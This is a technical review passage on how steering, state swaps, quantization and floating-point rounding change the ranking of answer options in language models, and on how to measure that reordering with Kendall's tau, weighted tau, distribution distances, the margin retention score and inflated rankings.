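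The formula alone isn't enough to predict which option gains more. Yu and colleagues also hypothesize that steering towards a likelier answer produces a larger relative gain for the answer that was likelier at the start. The hypothesis applies to vectors built from the difference between a likelier and a less likely answer.

One experiment on Gemma 3 4B used a single vector per dataset, calculated as the average difference between the hidden states for correct and wrong answers. The evaluation used 200 questions about social bias and 600 about safety. The model initially preferred the correct answer in half of each set and a wrong answer in the other half. The measure was how much the vector changed the log-probability of each answer's text, divided by the number of tokens in that text.

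The researchers had built the vector to favour correct answers, but whichever answer the model already preferred gained more from it, even when that answer was wrong.

This might explain some of Braun's wrong-way questions, if the model initially gave the other answer a higher probability. Nobody has tested that on Braun's data. The hypothesis can't hold for every steering vector, because in the Mistral Small experiment the injected vector raised the probability of "yes", the less likely answer.

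If the hypothesis held for every pair of options, a positive push along such a vector would widen every gap and could never reorder the options. A small push in the opposite direction would probably narrow the gaps and might reverse the smallest ones. Yu and colleagues compared only one correct and one wrong answer in each question, so they did not test the hypothesis on the order of the wrong answers.

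### A letter preference hidden in the vector

Researchers often build steering vectors from answer letters, which can introduce a preference for particular answer slots. Results in *StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seem to show this, although the paper does not discuss it. The researchers compared two steering vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B on 1,015 four-option Chinese medical questions. They steered one layer at a time and then scored the letters A to D.

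The first vector was the average difference between the hidden states at the correct letter and at a wrong letter. The wrong letter was A, unless A was correct, in which case it was B. A was therefore the wrong letter in most of the comparisons, so subtracting the vector should push the model towards A as well as make it less accurate.

When Gao and colleagues subtracted twice the unit-length vector, GLM's accuracy was 21.48% at 18 of the 35 layers they tested, and Qwen's was the same at one layer. The models are unlikely to have produced the same score so often by making separate mistakes. Most likely, at these layers they answered every question with the same letter, probably A, and that letter was correct for 218 of the 1,015. If the vector had simply reversed the models' judgement of what was correct, accuracy should have fallen towards zero.

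The second vector came from comparing two instructions, one asking for the correct option and the other for an incorrect one, with the letter kept the same. Subtracting it lowered accuracy less than subtracting the first vector at the same strength. Averaged over the layers, GLM's accuracy was 59.0% with the second vector and 37.2% with the first, while Qwen's was 71.2% and 52.3%.

These figures are consistent with an edit that changes the slot scores more than the content scores. But they measure only accuracy, so they don't show what happened to the other three letters.

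### Swapping states between two instructions

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues used two prompts about the same question. One asked the model to reason and pick the correct options, and the other asked it to pick the wrong ones. Both ended with an extra token that the model had never seen in training. The researchers replaced the hidden state at this token in one prompt with the hidden state from the other, in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen and 21 to 40 of GLM. The model then wrote its reasoning and answer as usual.

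The test used the medical questions and 4,607 questions from MMLU. The swap raised accuracy by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the model, the questions and the instruction. The model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly under two wordings of the instruction, so part of the gain may come from more consistent replies.

Gao and colleagues' experiment comes closest, of those described here, to measuring changes among the options below the top answer. They counted how many wrong options the model explicitly rejected in its replies before and after the swap. They call this count the "eliminated-incorrect mass", although it does not measure probability.

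| Model and questions | More wrong options rejected | Fewer wrong options rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 7.25% | 7.17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 11.31% | 9.29% |
| GLM-4-9B, MMLU | 9.75% | 7.52% |
| GLM-4-9B, medical | 15.24% | 11.39% |

For Qwen on MMLU, the count changed in 14.4% of cases, but increases exceeded decreases by only 0.08 percentage points. Gao and colleagues interpret the excess of increases as a better ability to eliminate wrong options. The difference for Qwen is too small to support this, but the differences for GLM are larger.

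The count is still a crude substitute for a ranking. It separates accepted options from rejected ones but doesn't capture the order within either group. It can also miss a change in which options the model rejects. If a model rejects oxygen and argon before the swap, and carbon dioxide and argon after it, the count is two both times.

### Decisions that change under compression

Compression affects every layer at once. *The Vulnerability Window* examines its effect on reward models, which score replies. The researchers stored each weight of eight reward models in 4 bits, using up to four quantization schemes per model. They compared the compressed models' choices with those of the 16-bit originals on 2,985 pairs of replies from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

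Each decision has two options. Its margin is the score of the better reply minus the score of the worse one, and a flip is a change in the margin's sign. This selection of results shows how little accuracy can reveal about the number of flips:

| Reward model | Quantization scheme | Change in accuracy (points) | Decisions changed | Became wrong | Became right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | INT4-RTN | −4.96 | 12.33% | 258 | 110 |
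| Llama 3.2 1B | NF4 | −0.03 | 3.99% | 60 | 59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | INT4-RTN | −0.34 | 3.02% | 50 | 40 |
| Qwen3 8B | NF4 | −0.20 | 1.21% | 21 | 15 |

In the most extreme case, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model changed 119 decisions, but 60 became wrong and 59 became right, so its accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%. Khan and T found that changes in an 8-bit language model's decisions also largely cancelled out.

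Quantization changed fewer decisions in larger models. Under NF4, the share of decisions that changed in the Qwen3 models fell from 6.8% at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.2% at 8 billion. On the same model, INT4-RTN, which rounds each weight to the nearest level, changed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many decisions as NF4.

The flips weren't always balanced. In another test, each of 1,260 maths problems came with one correct solution and three persuasive wrong ones. Under INT4-RTN, models smaller than 8 billion parameters made 146 harmful changes and 54 helpful ones. Decisions that were wrong at the start were more likely to flip than correct ones, but there were far fewer of them, so the imbalance doesn't show that rounding favours wrong answers.

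Choosing among many candidates produced more changes. The researchers had six compressed models score 64 solutions to each of 1,000 maths problems and selected the highest-scoring solution. That selection changed on 14.6% to 65.7% of the problems, depending on the model and compression scheme, while the final numerical answer changed on only 2.6% to 9.6%. Many of the 64 solutions reach the same answer, and their scores may be close together. The geometry predicts frequent reordering when many scores are nearly tied, but these figures cover only changes in first place.

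### How well does the Gaussian formula predict flips?

*The Vulnerability Window* also tests the formula Φ(−gap/σ) more extensively than the other work covered here. The researchers estimated σ from the changes in the margin on half of the RewardBench pairs and predicted the flip rate on the other half.

The formula describes quite well where flips occur. Depending on the setting, 88.9% to 100% of flips were on decisions whose original margin was less than 2σ (two noise units). When the researchers divided each model's margins by its own σ, the flip rates of six models under NF4 lay close to the predicted curve.

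This also explains why small models flip more often. In the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 24.9% of decisions were within two noise units of a tie, compared with 7.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model. That share had a correlation of 0.96 with the damage from compression, compared with 0.78 for σ alone. A model with large errors can still have few flips if its margins are even larger.

The formula was less accurate about the total number of flips, which it overestimated in all 30 settings (combinations of a reward model and a quantization scheme), typically by 20% to 45%. The researchers do not explain why.

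The formula could predict too many flips partly because compression can shrink margins without changing their sign. Suppose four decisions have margins of 4, 2, −2 and −4, and compression halves them all. No decision flips, but the changes in margin have a standard deviation of 1.58, so the formula predicts an average flip rate of about 5%. The researchers did find that compression shrank margins, but accounting for this did not improve their predictions on new data.

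The formula can also predict too few flips, as it did in two of the six settings where general language models acted as judges. The three models tested chose between two replies by answering "A" or "B", and their margin was the difference between the two letters' logits, averaged over both orders of the replies. This is closer to a multiple-choice question than a reward model's score is. The worst case was Qwen2.5-3B under INT4-RTN, where the formula predicted a flip rate of 23.6% and the actual rate was 37.6%.

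The researchers attribute the shortfall to flips at three to five noise units from a tie, where Gaussian noise should cause almost none. This can't fully explain the worst case, a judge with a shortfall of 14 percentage points. Only 10% of that judge's margins were wider than two noise units, so flips among them account for at most 10 of the 14 points.

A more general problem may be the formula's assumption that the error is independent of the original margin. Because 90% of the margins were within two noise units, the errors must have been about as large as the margins. If compression had replaced each margin with an unrelated number, about half of the decisions would have flipped, but the formula would have predicted only 25% to 30%. The actual rate of 37.6% lies between these figures, which suggests that compression partly erased this judge's preferences instead of adding noise to them.

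The formula is no better than the margin alone at predicting which decisions will flip, because σ is the same for every decision within one model and both therefore rank the decisions in the same order. That ranking predicts flips well, with an AUROC of 0.927. Compressing the model and counting the flips in a sample predicted the total number of flips on similar data more accurately than the formula did.

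The tests covered only choices between two replies, so they don't show whether the formula works equally well for second and third place. With four options, each pair would need its own σ, since some gaps may change more than others.

### The order that these studies leave out

None of these experiments that directly edited hidden states reports the order of all the options before and after the edit. Some used questions with only two options. Others used more options but reported only a single choice, a count or one pair of options.

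| Study | Options per question | What the study recorded | Evidence about the order below the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerge and Evans | 4 (MMLU) | Written answer | None |
| Fornasiere and colleagues | 2 | Top answer | Not applicable |
| *Introspection or confusion?* | 2 | Margin | Not applicable |
| Braun | 2 | Change in margin | Not applicable |
| Yu and colleagues, steering | 2 to 4 | Relative gains of a correct and a wrong answer | One pair per question |
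| Gao and colleagues, swapped states | 4 | Accuracy and number of rejected options | How many options the model rejected, not their order |
| Gao and colleagues, steering | 4 | Accuracy | None |

The missing measurement is a direct comparison of a model's answer rankings before and after steering, which isn't technically difficult. Yu and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in a separate experiment without edits. They trained probes to score the answers, then checked how often the probes' scores and the model's own probabilities put each pair of options within a question in the same order. On a set of four-option science questions, the best probes for each model matched about 80% to 84% of the pairs, equivalent to a Kendall's tau of 0.6 to 0.7.

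In some cases, researchers already had the necessary scores. In their steering experiment, Gao and colleagues scored all four letters on 1,015 questions, for two vectors, four nonzero strengths and 61 layers across the two models. This produced nearly half a million rankings of the four options, but the paper reports only how often the correct letter came first.

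## How is rank instability measured?

To measure rank instability, a researcher saves every option's score before and after an edit, then chooses how to compare the two rankings. The same edit can look severe on one measure and negligible on another. Some common measures also produce fairly high scores for a ranking whose lower options are in random order.

### Five edits to one question

The atmosphere question can serve as a test case, with logits of 6.0 for nitrogen, 2.1 for oxygen, 2.0 for carbon dioxide and 0.5 for argon. Four of the five edits below swap the logits of two options, and the fifth halves every logit.

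| Edit | Top answer flips | Pairs swapped (of 6) | Kendall's tau | Top-weighted tau | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen and oxygen exchange | Yes | 1 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.940 | 3.66 |
| Oxygen and carbon dioxide exchange | No | 1 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Carbon dioxide and argon exchange | No | 1 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Oxygen and argon exchange | No | 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
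| Every logit halves | No | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.214 | 0.168 |

Only the exchange between nitrogen and oxygen causes a flip. Some papers define a flip more narrowly. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed models, defines it as a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one or the reverse, which excludes switches between two wrong options.

Kendall's tau is the number of answer pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. Four answers form six pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

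The last two columns compare the probabilities instead of the order. If p_i and q_i are the option probabilities before and after the edit, the total variation distance is

½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|,

which is the share of the probability that has moved between options. The KL divergence is

Σ_i p_i ln(p_i/q_i),

which gives most weight to options that were likely before the edit.

Kendall's tau exaggerates swaps between options that were almost tied. When oxygen and carbon dioxide swap ranks, only 0.2% of the probability moves, but tau falls as much as when oxygen replaces nitrogen as the top answer.

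Distances between distributions have the opposite weakness, because they measure how much probability moves and ignore the order of the options. Exchanging oxygen and argon reverses the order below nitrogen but moves only 1.5% of the probability, while halving the logits moves 21% without changing the order. As long as nitrogen keeps its probability of 0.959, rearranging the other options cannot produce a total variation above 0.041.

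These distances track changes in the top answer well. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* found that KL divergence correlated well with its flips. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* fitted the relation and found that the flip rate was about equal to the total variation and followed a power law in KL divergence. Neither result covers the order of the remaining options.

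One remedy is to rescale the probabilities of the lower options to sum to one and calculate the distance over those options alone. The total variation distance is then 0.045 when oxygen and carbon dioxide exchange logits, 0.33 when carbon dioxide and argon do, and 0.38 when oxygen and argon do. Halving the logits gives 0.09 without changing the order, so a distance above zero still doesn't prove that any options have swapped.

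### Ties and near ties

Two options can have the same logit, especially if the model stores its logits in a low-precision number format. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) gives the version of tau that Kendall introduced in 1945 to handle ties. A pair counts as +1 if both rankings put it in the same order, −1 if they put it in opposite orders, and 0 if it is tied in either. Tau is the sum of these values divided by √(U₁U₂), where U₁ and U₂ are the numbers of untied pairs in the two rankings.

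Suppose an edit moves both oxygen and carbon dioxide to 2.05. Five pairs keep their order and one becomes tied, so tau is 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91. A program that broke the tie by letter would instead give 1 or 0.67, depending on the two options' letters.

This version treats a gap of zero differently from a gap of 0.001, although the two are nearly the same. *Weighting by Tying* (2023) describes a more gradual approach called fuzzy rank correlation, in which one value can be partly smaller than another and partly equal to it. A swap then counts for less when the two positions are hard to tell apart. Using this approach on option logits would shrink the penalty for the swap between oxygen and carbon dioxide, but the researcher would have to choose how close two logits must be to count as nearly equal.

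### Giving more weight to the top

Many rankings have a long tail whose order hardly matters. Vigna compared ways of ranking Wikipedia pages by importance. Two of them, the number of incoming links and Google's PageRank, produced very similar lists of top pages, but their tau was only 0.75 because they often disagreed about obscure pages. Among pages with just one or two incoming links, tau was 0.31.

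Vigna's solution is a weighted tau, in which each pair's weight is the sum of its two items' weights. An item's weight is 1 divided by its rank, so first place has a weight of 1 and second place 1/2. Since the two rankings may put an item in different places, Vigna computes the weighted tau once with each ranking's weights and averages the results. The weighted tau between the rankings by incoming links and by PageRank was 0.95.

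The top-weighted column in the table above uses this method. In other schemes, the weights fall more steeply down the ranking. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) gives a four-item example in which swapping the first two items counts as 1/4 and swapping the last two counts as 1/64.

Top-weighting is a poor choice for detecting reordering below the top answer because it gives those changes less weight. It suits search results, where most people read only the first few.

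Some weighted measures also lose plain tau's property of averaging zero over random rankings. *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (Lombardo, 2025) explains that plain tau values cancel because every ranking has a reverse whose tau has the opposite sign. Weighted values may not cancel if a pair's weight depends on both rankings at once. In a test with film ratings, a randomly ordered list had a plain tau of 0.02 with the true ranking but a weighted tau of −0.28, which Lombardo's correction brought to 0.001.

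Vigna's version doesn't need this correction. Each half of its calculation takes the weights from only one ranking, so every pair is equally likely to add or subtract its weight.

### The chance level under a fixed top answer

Even plain tau has a misleading chance level when the top answer stays the same. Suppose an edit leaves nitrogen first and puts the other three options in random order. Tau then averages 0.5 rather than 0, because three of the six pairs include nitrogen and keep their order, while the other three are equally likely to swap or stay and add 0 on average.

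With *n* options, *n* − 1 of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs include the top answer, so the chance level is

(n − 1) / [n(n − 1)/2] = 2/n.

When the top answer stays fixed and the others are ordered at random, tau averages 0.5 with four options and 0.2 with ten. An average tau of 0.5 would therefore mean that the order below the top answer is completely random on a four-option test but partly preserved on a ten-option test. Giving more weight to the top ranks makes this problem worse, since Vigna's weights raise the chance level for four options to 0.65.

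Kendall's W measures the agreement among several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores can also be misleading, because *m* random rankings score 1/*m* on average, which is 0.50 for two rankings. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark that ranks 20 language models by their cultural values, therefore compares each result with 20,000 sets of random rankings. Researchers can make a similar comparison for tau by keeping the top answer in place and shuffling the other options many times.

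An easier solution is to leave out the top answer and compute tau on the lower options alone, where chance gives 0. If the top answer hasn't changed, the two versions are related by

τ_all = 2/n + (1 − 2/n) · τ_lower.

For four options, a tau of 0.67 over the whole ranking becomes 0.33 over the lower three. The same formula can convert averages from published studies if those averages cover only questions whose top answer did not change.

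Three options have just three pairs, so the lower tau can take only four values:

| Pairs swapped | Lower tau | Probability in a random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1/3 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 1/3 |
| 3 | −1 | 1/6 |

Perfect agreement on one question with three lower-ranked options is weak evidence of stability, because it happens by chance one time in six. With nine lower-ranked options, the chance is one in 362,880.

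The flip rate is still needed alongside tau, because a high tau over all the items doesn't guarantee a stable first place. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) found this in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, where they ranked 20 prompts, rather than answer options, by accuracy on random samples of questions. With samples of 200 MMLU questions, the rankings for Qwen2.5-7B had an average tau of 0.70, but the same prompt came first in only one of ten pairs of samples. The leading prompts had similar accuracy, so small differences between the samples reordered them.

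Du and colleagues also report the top-*k* overlap, the share of the best *k* items that two rankings have in common. For answer options, the overlap of the top two would show whether the runner-up had changed. This measure also has a raised chance level, because the overlap averages 0.67 if the top answer stays fixed and the other three options are in random order.

### From one question to many

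Suppose a researcher runs each of five questions 100 times, with fresh noise each time. In these invented results, the lowest-ranked option always stays last, so if the top answer also stays the same, the only possible change is a swap between second and third place.

| Question | Margin | Gap between second and third | Flips in 100 runs | Runs with the same top answer | Swaps in those runs | Average lower tau |
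|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 0.10 | 0 | 100 | 37 (37%) | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.20 | 0 | 100 | 0 (0%) | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 100 | 16 (16%) | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 35 | 65 | 26 (40%) | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 50 | 50 | 22 (44%) | 0.71 |

The flip rate is 85 out of 500, or 17%. For the lower options, averaging the five questions' swap rates gives 27.4%, and the average lower tau is 0.82. Pooling all 415 runs with an unchanged top answer gives a swap rate of 24.3% instead, because question 2 then counts twice as much as question 5. Averaging by question is usually better, since the aim is to describe the questions rather than the runs that kept their top answer.

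Counting only runs in which the top answer is unchanged creates a selection problem. The definition of reordering below the top answer requires this restriction, but it removes runs mainly from questions with small margins, which in this example also have the least stable lower order. A researcher who dropped every question whose top answer ever changed would keep only questions 1 to 3 and report a swap rate of 17.7%.

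Stronger noise causes more runs to be excluded, so results at different noise strengths come from different mixtures of questions. A rising flip rate could even make the order of the lower-ranked answers look more stable in the runs that remain. Researchers should report how many runs they kept for each question.

They can also avoid the selection by removing the original top answer from both rankings and comparing the other options in every run, including those in which the top answer flipped. This measures something slightly different, because one of the other options has become the top answer in some runs, but it uses every run of every question at every noise strength.

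An average swap rate can be high because many options were nearly tied or because the edit changed the logits a lot. Plotting the swap rate against the original gap distinguishes these causes. In the example, the rate falls from 44% at a gap of 0.05 to 16% at 0.30 and 0% at 1.20, close to the Gaussian formula's prediction for σ = 0.3.

Separate curves for each pair of adjacent ranks would help explain any extra reordering among lower-ranked answers. If the curve for first and second place matches the curve for second and third, the extra reordering comes from smaller gaps. If the curve for second and third is higher at the same gap, the edit must be changing the lower gaps more.

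### Uncertainty and the order of the options

Repeated runs on the same question measure how often its ranking changes. In question 1, second and third place swap in about a third of runs, but a single run would show only whether they swapped that time. Extra runs can't make up for having too few questions, because they don't show how other questions would behave.

The bootstrap is a standard way to estimate how much an average result depends on which questions were in the test. The researcher draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. The spread of the averages over thousands of draws gives the estimate.

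The standard error of the average swap rate across the five questions is about 7.5 percentage points. Treating the 415 runs as independent would give about 2.1 points, and with 10,000 runs per question it would give 0.2, even though the test would still contain only five questions. A real test needs far more than five questions for the bootstrap to be reliable. Quantization and fixed steering vectors usually have no random draws to repeat, so variation between questions is the main source of uncertainty.

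In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) studied top answers under different option orders. They used 1,140 questions from MMLU and 1,172 from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, and resampled whole questions 10,000 times.

When the order of the options changes, researchers have to match them by content. Suppose the list changes from oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, argon to argon, oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, and the model ranks the four gases as before. The ranking of the letters changes from B, A, C, D to C, B, D, A. Matching by letter would give a tau of 0, whereas matching by content correctly gives 1.

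Hanna and Feng mapped each chosen letter back to its option before counting flips across the cyclic orders. They also measured how much accuracy varied with the position of the correct answer. When they told Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering MMLU questions, this variation fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points, but the flip rate barely changed (54.7% before, 53.3% after).

A method can have a flip rate of zero and still be inaccurate. In one test, the model wrote an answer without seeing the options, and a program then chose the option whose text was most similar to that answer. The order of the options couldn't affect the result, so the flip rate was zero, but accuracy fell sharply.

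*Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) found that several measures of answer changes depended on which option orders the researchers used. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if both models were tested on the same orders.

### The margin retention score

All the measures described so far use the model's output. *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the hidden states instead. Its margin retention score estimates how much of the top answer's lead remains when the question changes in a way that shouldn't affect the answer.

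The calculation resembles Hu and colleagues' linear estimate. It multiplies the difference between the last-position hidden states for a reference version and an altered version of a question by the Jacobian of the option logits, calculated on the reference version. The result, δ_k, estimates how much each option's logit changes. For every rival *k* of the original top answer *t*, the relative loss is

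L_k = (δ_k − δ_t) / max(z_t − z_k, 0.5).

The floor of 0.5 prevents a tiny lead from producing an enormous loss. The researchers take the largest L_k, or zero if no rival gained, and call it D. They average D over three layers, at 50%, 65% and 80% of the model's depth. The score is then

MRS = 1 / (1 + average D).

Suppose nitrogen led oxygen by 3.9, and oxygen gains 0.78 on it at all three layers. If no other option closes a larger fraction of its own gap, D is 0.78/3.9 = 0.2 and the score is 0.83. The score is 0.5 if nitrogen loses its whole lead, and 1 if no option gains on it.

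To test the score, Shi and colleagues built MMStableBench, a set of 19,452 four-option questions about plants, animals and landmarks. Each question comes with a photograph and has five altered versions: a paraphrase, a closer photograph, a more distant one, a new order of the options and a translation. The researchers first tested four model families on about 205,000 candidate facts without pictures and kept only the facts that all four got right. Stability may therefore be lower on less familiar material.

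They tested 15 models that can process both images and text. These five show the range:

| Model | Accuracy | MRS: paraphrase | MRS: photographs | MRS: option order | MRS: translation | MRS: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 65.9% | 0.855 | 0.836 | 0.613 | 0.712 | 0.770 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 87.0% | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.967 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.8% | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.898 | 0.918 | 0.946 |
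| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.4% | 0.957 | 0.954 | 0.855 | 0.915 | 0.927 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.412 | 0.803 | 0.757 |

Higher accuracy didn't always bring a higher score. Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate than the 9-billion-parameter version but retained slightly less of its margin.

The score provides information that the original margin doesn't. In four models, Shi and colleagues tried to distinguish altered questions on which the top answer flipped from those on which it didn't. The margin and the type of alteration together gave an average AUROC of 0.814, and adding the score raised it to 0.886. Among questions with similar margins, the score alone reached 0.793, compared with 0.580 for the margin.

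This seems to conflict with the results of Hu and colleagues, whose estimate did worse than the margin. They took their estimate at half depth, which may explain part of the difference. In Shi and colleagues' data, a score from half depth alone had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the full score for individual questions, compared with 0.94 for a score from 80% depth.

Calculating the score requires the hidden state from the altered question, so these tests detect flips rather than forecast them. In a separate test, the researchers calculated each question's stability from four kinds of alteration and then checked accuracy on the fifth. Accuracy was higher on the most stable quarter of questions than on the least stable quarter, by 18.0 percentage points in DeepSeek-VL-7B.

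The linear estimate is reasonably accurate but far from exact. Across the 15 models, its rank correlation with the actual change in the margin averaged 0.82, and it correctly identified decreases in 85% of cases. The score also treats a larger lead the same as an unchanged one.

The low scores for new option orders are harder to interpret because the Jacobian comes from the reference version. If the correct answer is B in that version and C in the new order, a model that follows the answer correctly may shift its hidden state from B towards C, which the formula would count as a loss. Shi and colleagues reply that they measure layers where the model still represents mostly content, and that InternVL3.5-38B scores 0.971 under new orders.

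That high score shows that the problem isn't inevitable, but other models may still have it. Accuracy stayed largely the same under every kind of alteration, even in the LLaVA models, whose scores fell furthest when the options moved. This is consistent with part of the fall coming from the change in the answer's letter.

The score also doesn't measure changes in the order of the lower options. If carbon dioxide gains 0.2 on oxygen while neither gains on nitrogen, carbon dioxide and oxygen swap places but the score stays at 1. The Jacobian has a row for every option, so the same calculation could predict all six pairwise gaps, but Shi and colleagues report only the top answer's leads.

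### Reporting more than one ranking

When scores are nearly tied, Liang and colleagues' method, the inflated full ranking, returns every order that the scores don't rule out instead of just one.

The method builds each ranking from the top down. At each place, it allows the highest-scoring remaining item and any other item that a small change in the scores, of size ε, could put clearly ahead. The researcher chooses ε. When only two items are close, the method allows both if their scores differ by less than ε/√2.

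With ε = 0.2, this threshold is 0.14. Nitrogen leads by more than that, so only nitrogen can rank first. Oxygen and carbon dioxide are 0.1 apart, so either can rank second. The method therefore returns two rankings: nitrogen, oxygen, carbon dioxide, argon; and nitrogen, carbon dioxide, oxygen, argon.

Liang and colleagues prove that if the scores change by a length of less than ε, the sets of rankings before and after the change share at least one ranking. Swapping the logits of oxygen and carbon dioxide changes the scores by a length of 0.14 and leaves the set unchanged. Swapping those of carbon dioxide and argon changes the scores by a length of 2.1, and the new set shares no ranking with the original. Tau is 0.67 for both swaps, so it doesn't distinguish the trivial one from the substantial one, but comparing the sets does.

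In a simulation, Liang and colleagues ranked five variables by their estimated importance in a statistical model and then removed one of the 50 data points at a time. The ordinary ranking changed in 17.6% of removals on average. The new method returns a set of one or more rankings, with an average of 1.76 per set. The sets from before and after a removal had no ranking in common in 1.6% of removals.

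A version for picking the top *k* items gave similar results on Netflix ratings from samples of 1,000 users. Removing one user changed the ordinary list of the 20 best films 12% of the time. The top-*k* version returned 21.2 films on average, and its lists before and after a removal shared fewer than 20 films only 0.9% of the time.

The sets of rankings can become too large to be useful. If all nine lower options on a ten-option question are nearly tied, the method may return 362,880 rankings. Listing the pairs whose order is clear is then more practical. No other method can determine the order of a pair that this one leaves undecided if it offers the same guarantee, always includes the ordinary ranking and treats all items alike.

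The result depends heavily on ε, since almost any ranking looks stable if ε is large enough. For option logits, a sensible starting value is the noise floor, or how much the logits vary between unedited runs of the same question.

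## How much reordering happens with no edit at all?

Running the same model twice on the same prompt can produce slightly different logits, even without random sampling. If that variation alone can swap oxygen and carbon dioxide in the ranking, a swap after an edit isn't evidence that the edit caused it. Experiments on edited activations therefore need to estimate how much reordering happens without an edit.

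### Why identical inputs can give different logits

Computers round after each addition, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Just above 1, bfloat16 values are about 0.0078 apart. Adding either small number to 1.0 leaves it at 1.0, because each is less than half that gap. But adding the small numbers to each other first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result.

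A logit is the sum of thousands of products. A GPU splits that sum into parts, and the split depends on its kernel (the low-level program that does the arithmetic). The kernel can change with the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of prompts processed together). Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same automatic search for the fastest settings on three Nvidia chips. The search selected the same settings on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix sizes, and repeating it on a single chip changed the selection for one of the nine.

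Rounding differences also arise inside every layer, so they enter the hidden states early and pass through the later layers like any other small perturbation.

### Rounding can create ties

The gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values grows with the size of the numbers. Between 16 and 32, it is 0.125. If the logits are 20.02 for oxygen and 20.05 for carbon dioxide, both round to 20.0, and the tie-breaking rule determines their order.

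Cooper and colleagues' software breaks ties in favor of the token with the lower vocabulary number. If the letters are numbered alphabetically, A beats C, so oxygen would rank above carbon dioxide in the original layout and below it if they swapped letters. A tie-breaking rule can therefore look like a slot preference. *Jeva* (2026) describes the same problem for programs that pick the first of several tied options, and solves it by breaking ties by the option's identity instead of its position in the list.

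Rounding can also exaggerate a gap. If noise raises carbon dioxide's logit from 20.05 to 20.07, it rounds to 20.125, and carbon dioxide appears to lead oxygen by 0.125 when the true lead is 0.05.

Exact ties are common enough to affect results. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, the two most likely tokens were tied at 0.15% to 6.21% of text-generation steps, depending on the model and the text, with a median of 1.16%. Ties accounted for most flips under the smallest perturbations, so the study recomputed the output layer in 32 bits before analysing the margins.

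Converting the logits to 32 bits afterwards is only a partial remedy. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025), which deals with ranking search results, recommends doing this before turning logits into scores, so that the scoring step doesn't create new ties. For example, the sigmoid function, which turns a single logit into a probability, gives 1.0 for both 6.5 and 7.0 in bfloat16. But the conversion can't separate two logits that the model has already rounded to 20.0.

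### Long written answers magnify the differences

When a model writes a long answer, one changed token can alter everything after it. Yuan and colleagues tested four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, with each model always choosing the most likely token. In bfloat16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups. The standard deviation was 1.71 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers. Both figures fell to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

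In one example, two runs produced the same text up to a token where their top choices differed. The first run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The gap between the two logits was 0.125 in the first run, which is the spacing between adjacent bfloat16 values from 16 to 32, and almost zero in the second. The tokens in third, fourth and fifth place had the same order in both runs, but this is a single case.

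Cooper and colleagues compared the margin between the top two tokens with how much that margin shifted from one chip to another. In bfloat16, the median shift was 0.063. The median margin was much larger, at 4 to 19 depending on the model, but about 1% of margins were below 0.1. Where the text first diverged, the median margin was 0.125.

They estimate the chance of a flip at one token as

p = ½ × P(margin < |shift|),

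where the half reflects that only a shift towards the runner-up can change the order. Over L tokens, the chance of at least one flip is 1 − (1 − p)^L. Suppose small margins have a density of 0.1 per logit, which is within the range they measured, and every shift is 0.063. Then p is about 0.3%, but over 1,000 tokens the chance of a flip is 96%. The formula typically predicted 1.5 times as much divergence as they measured, which is reasonably close for problems whose answers run to thousands of tokens.

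The same calculation applies to the lower ranks in a single scoring pass. In the earlier invented example, where small gaps were five times as common between second and third place as between first and second, a shift of 0.063 would change the top answer on 0.3% of questions and swap second and third place on 1.6%.

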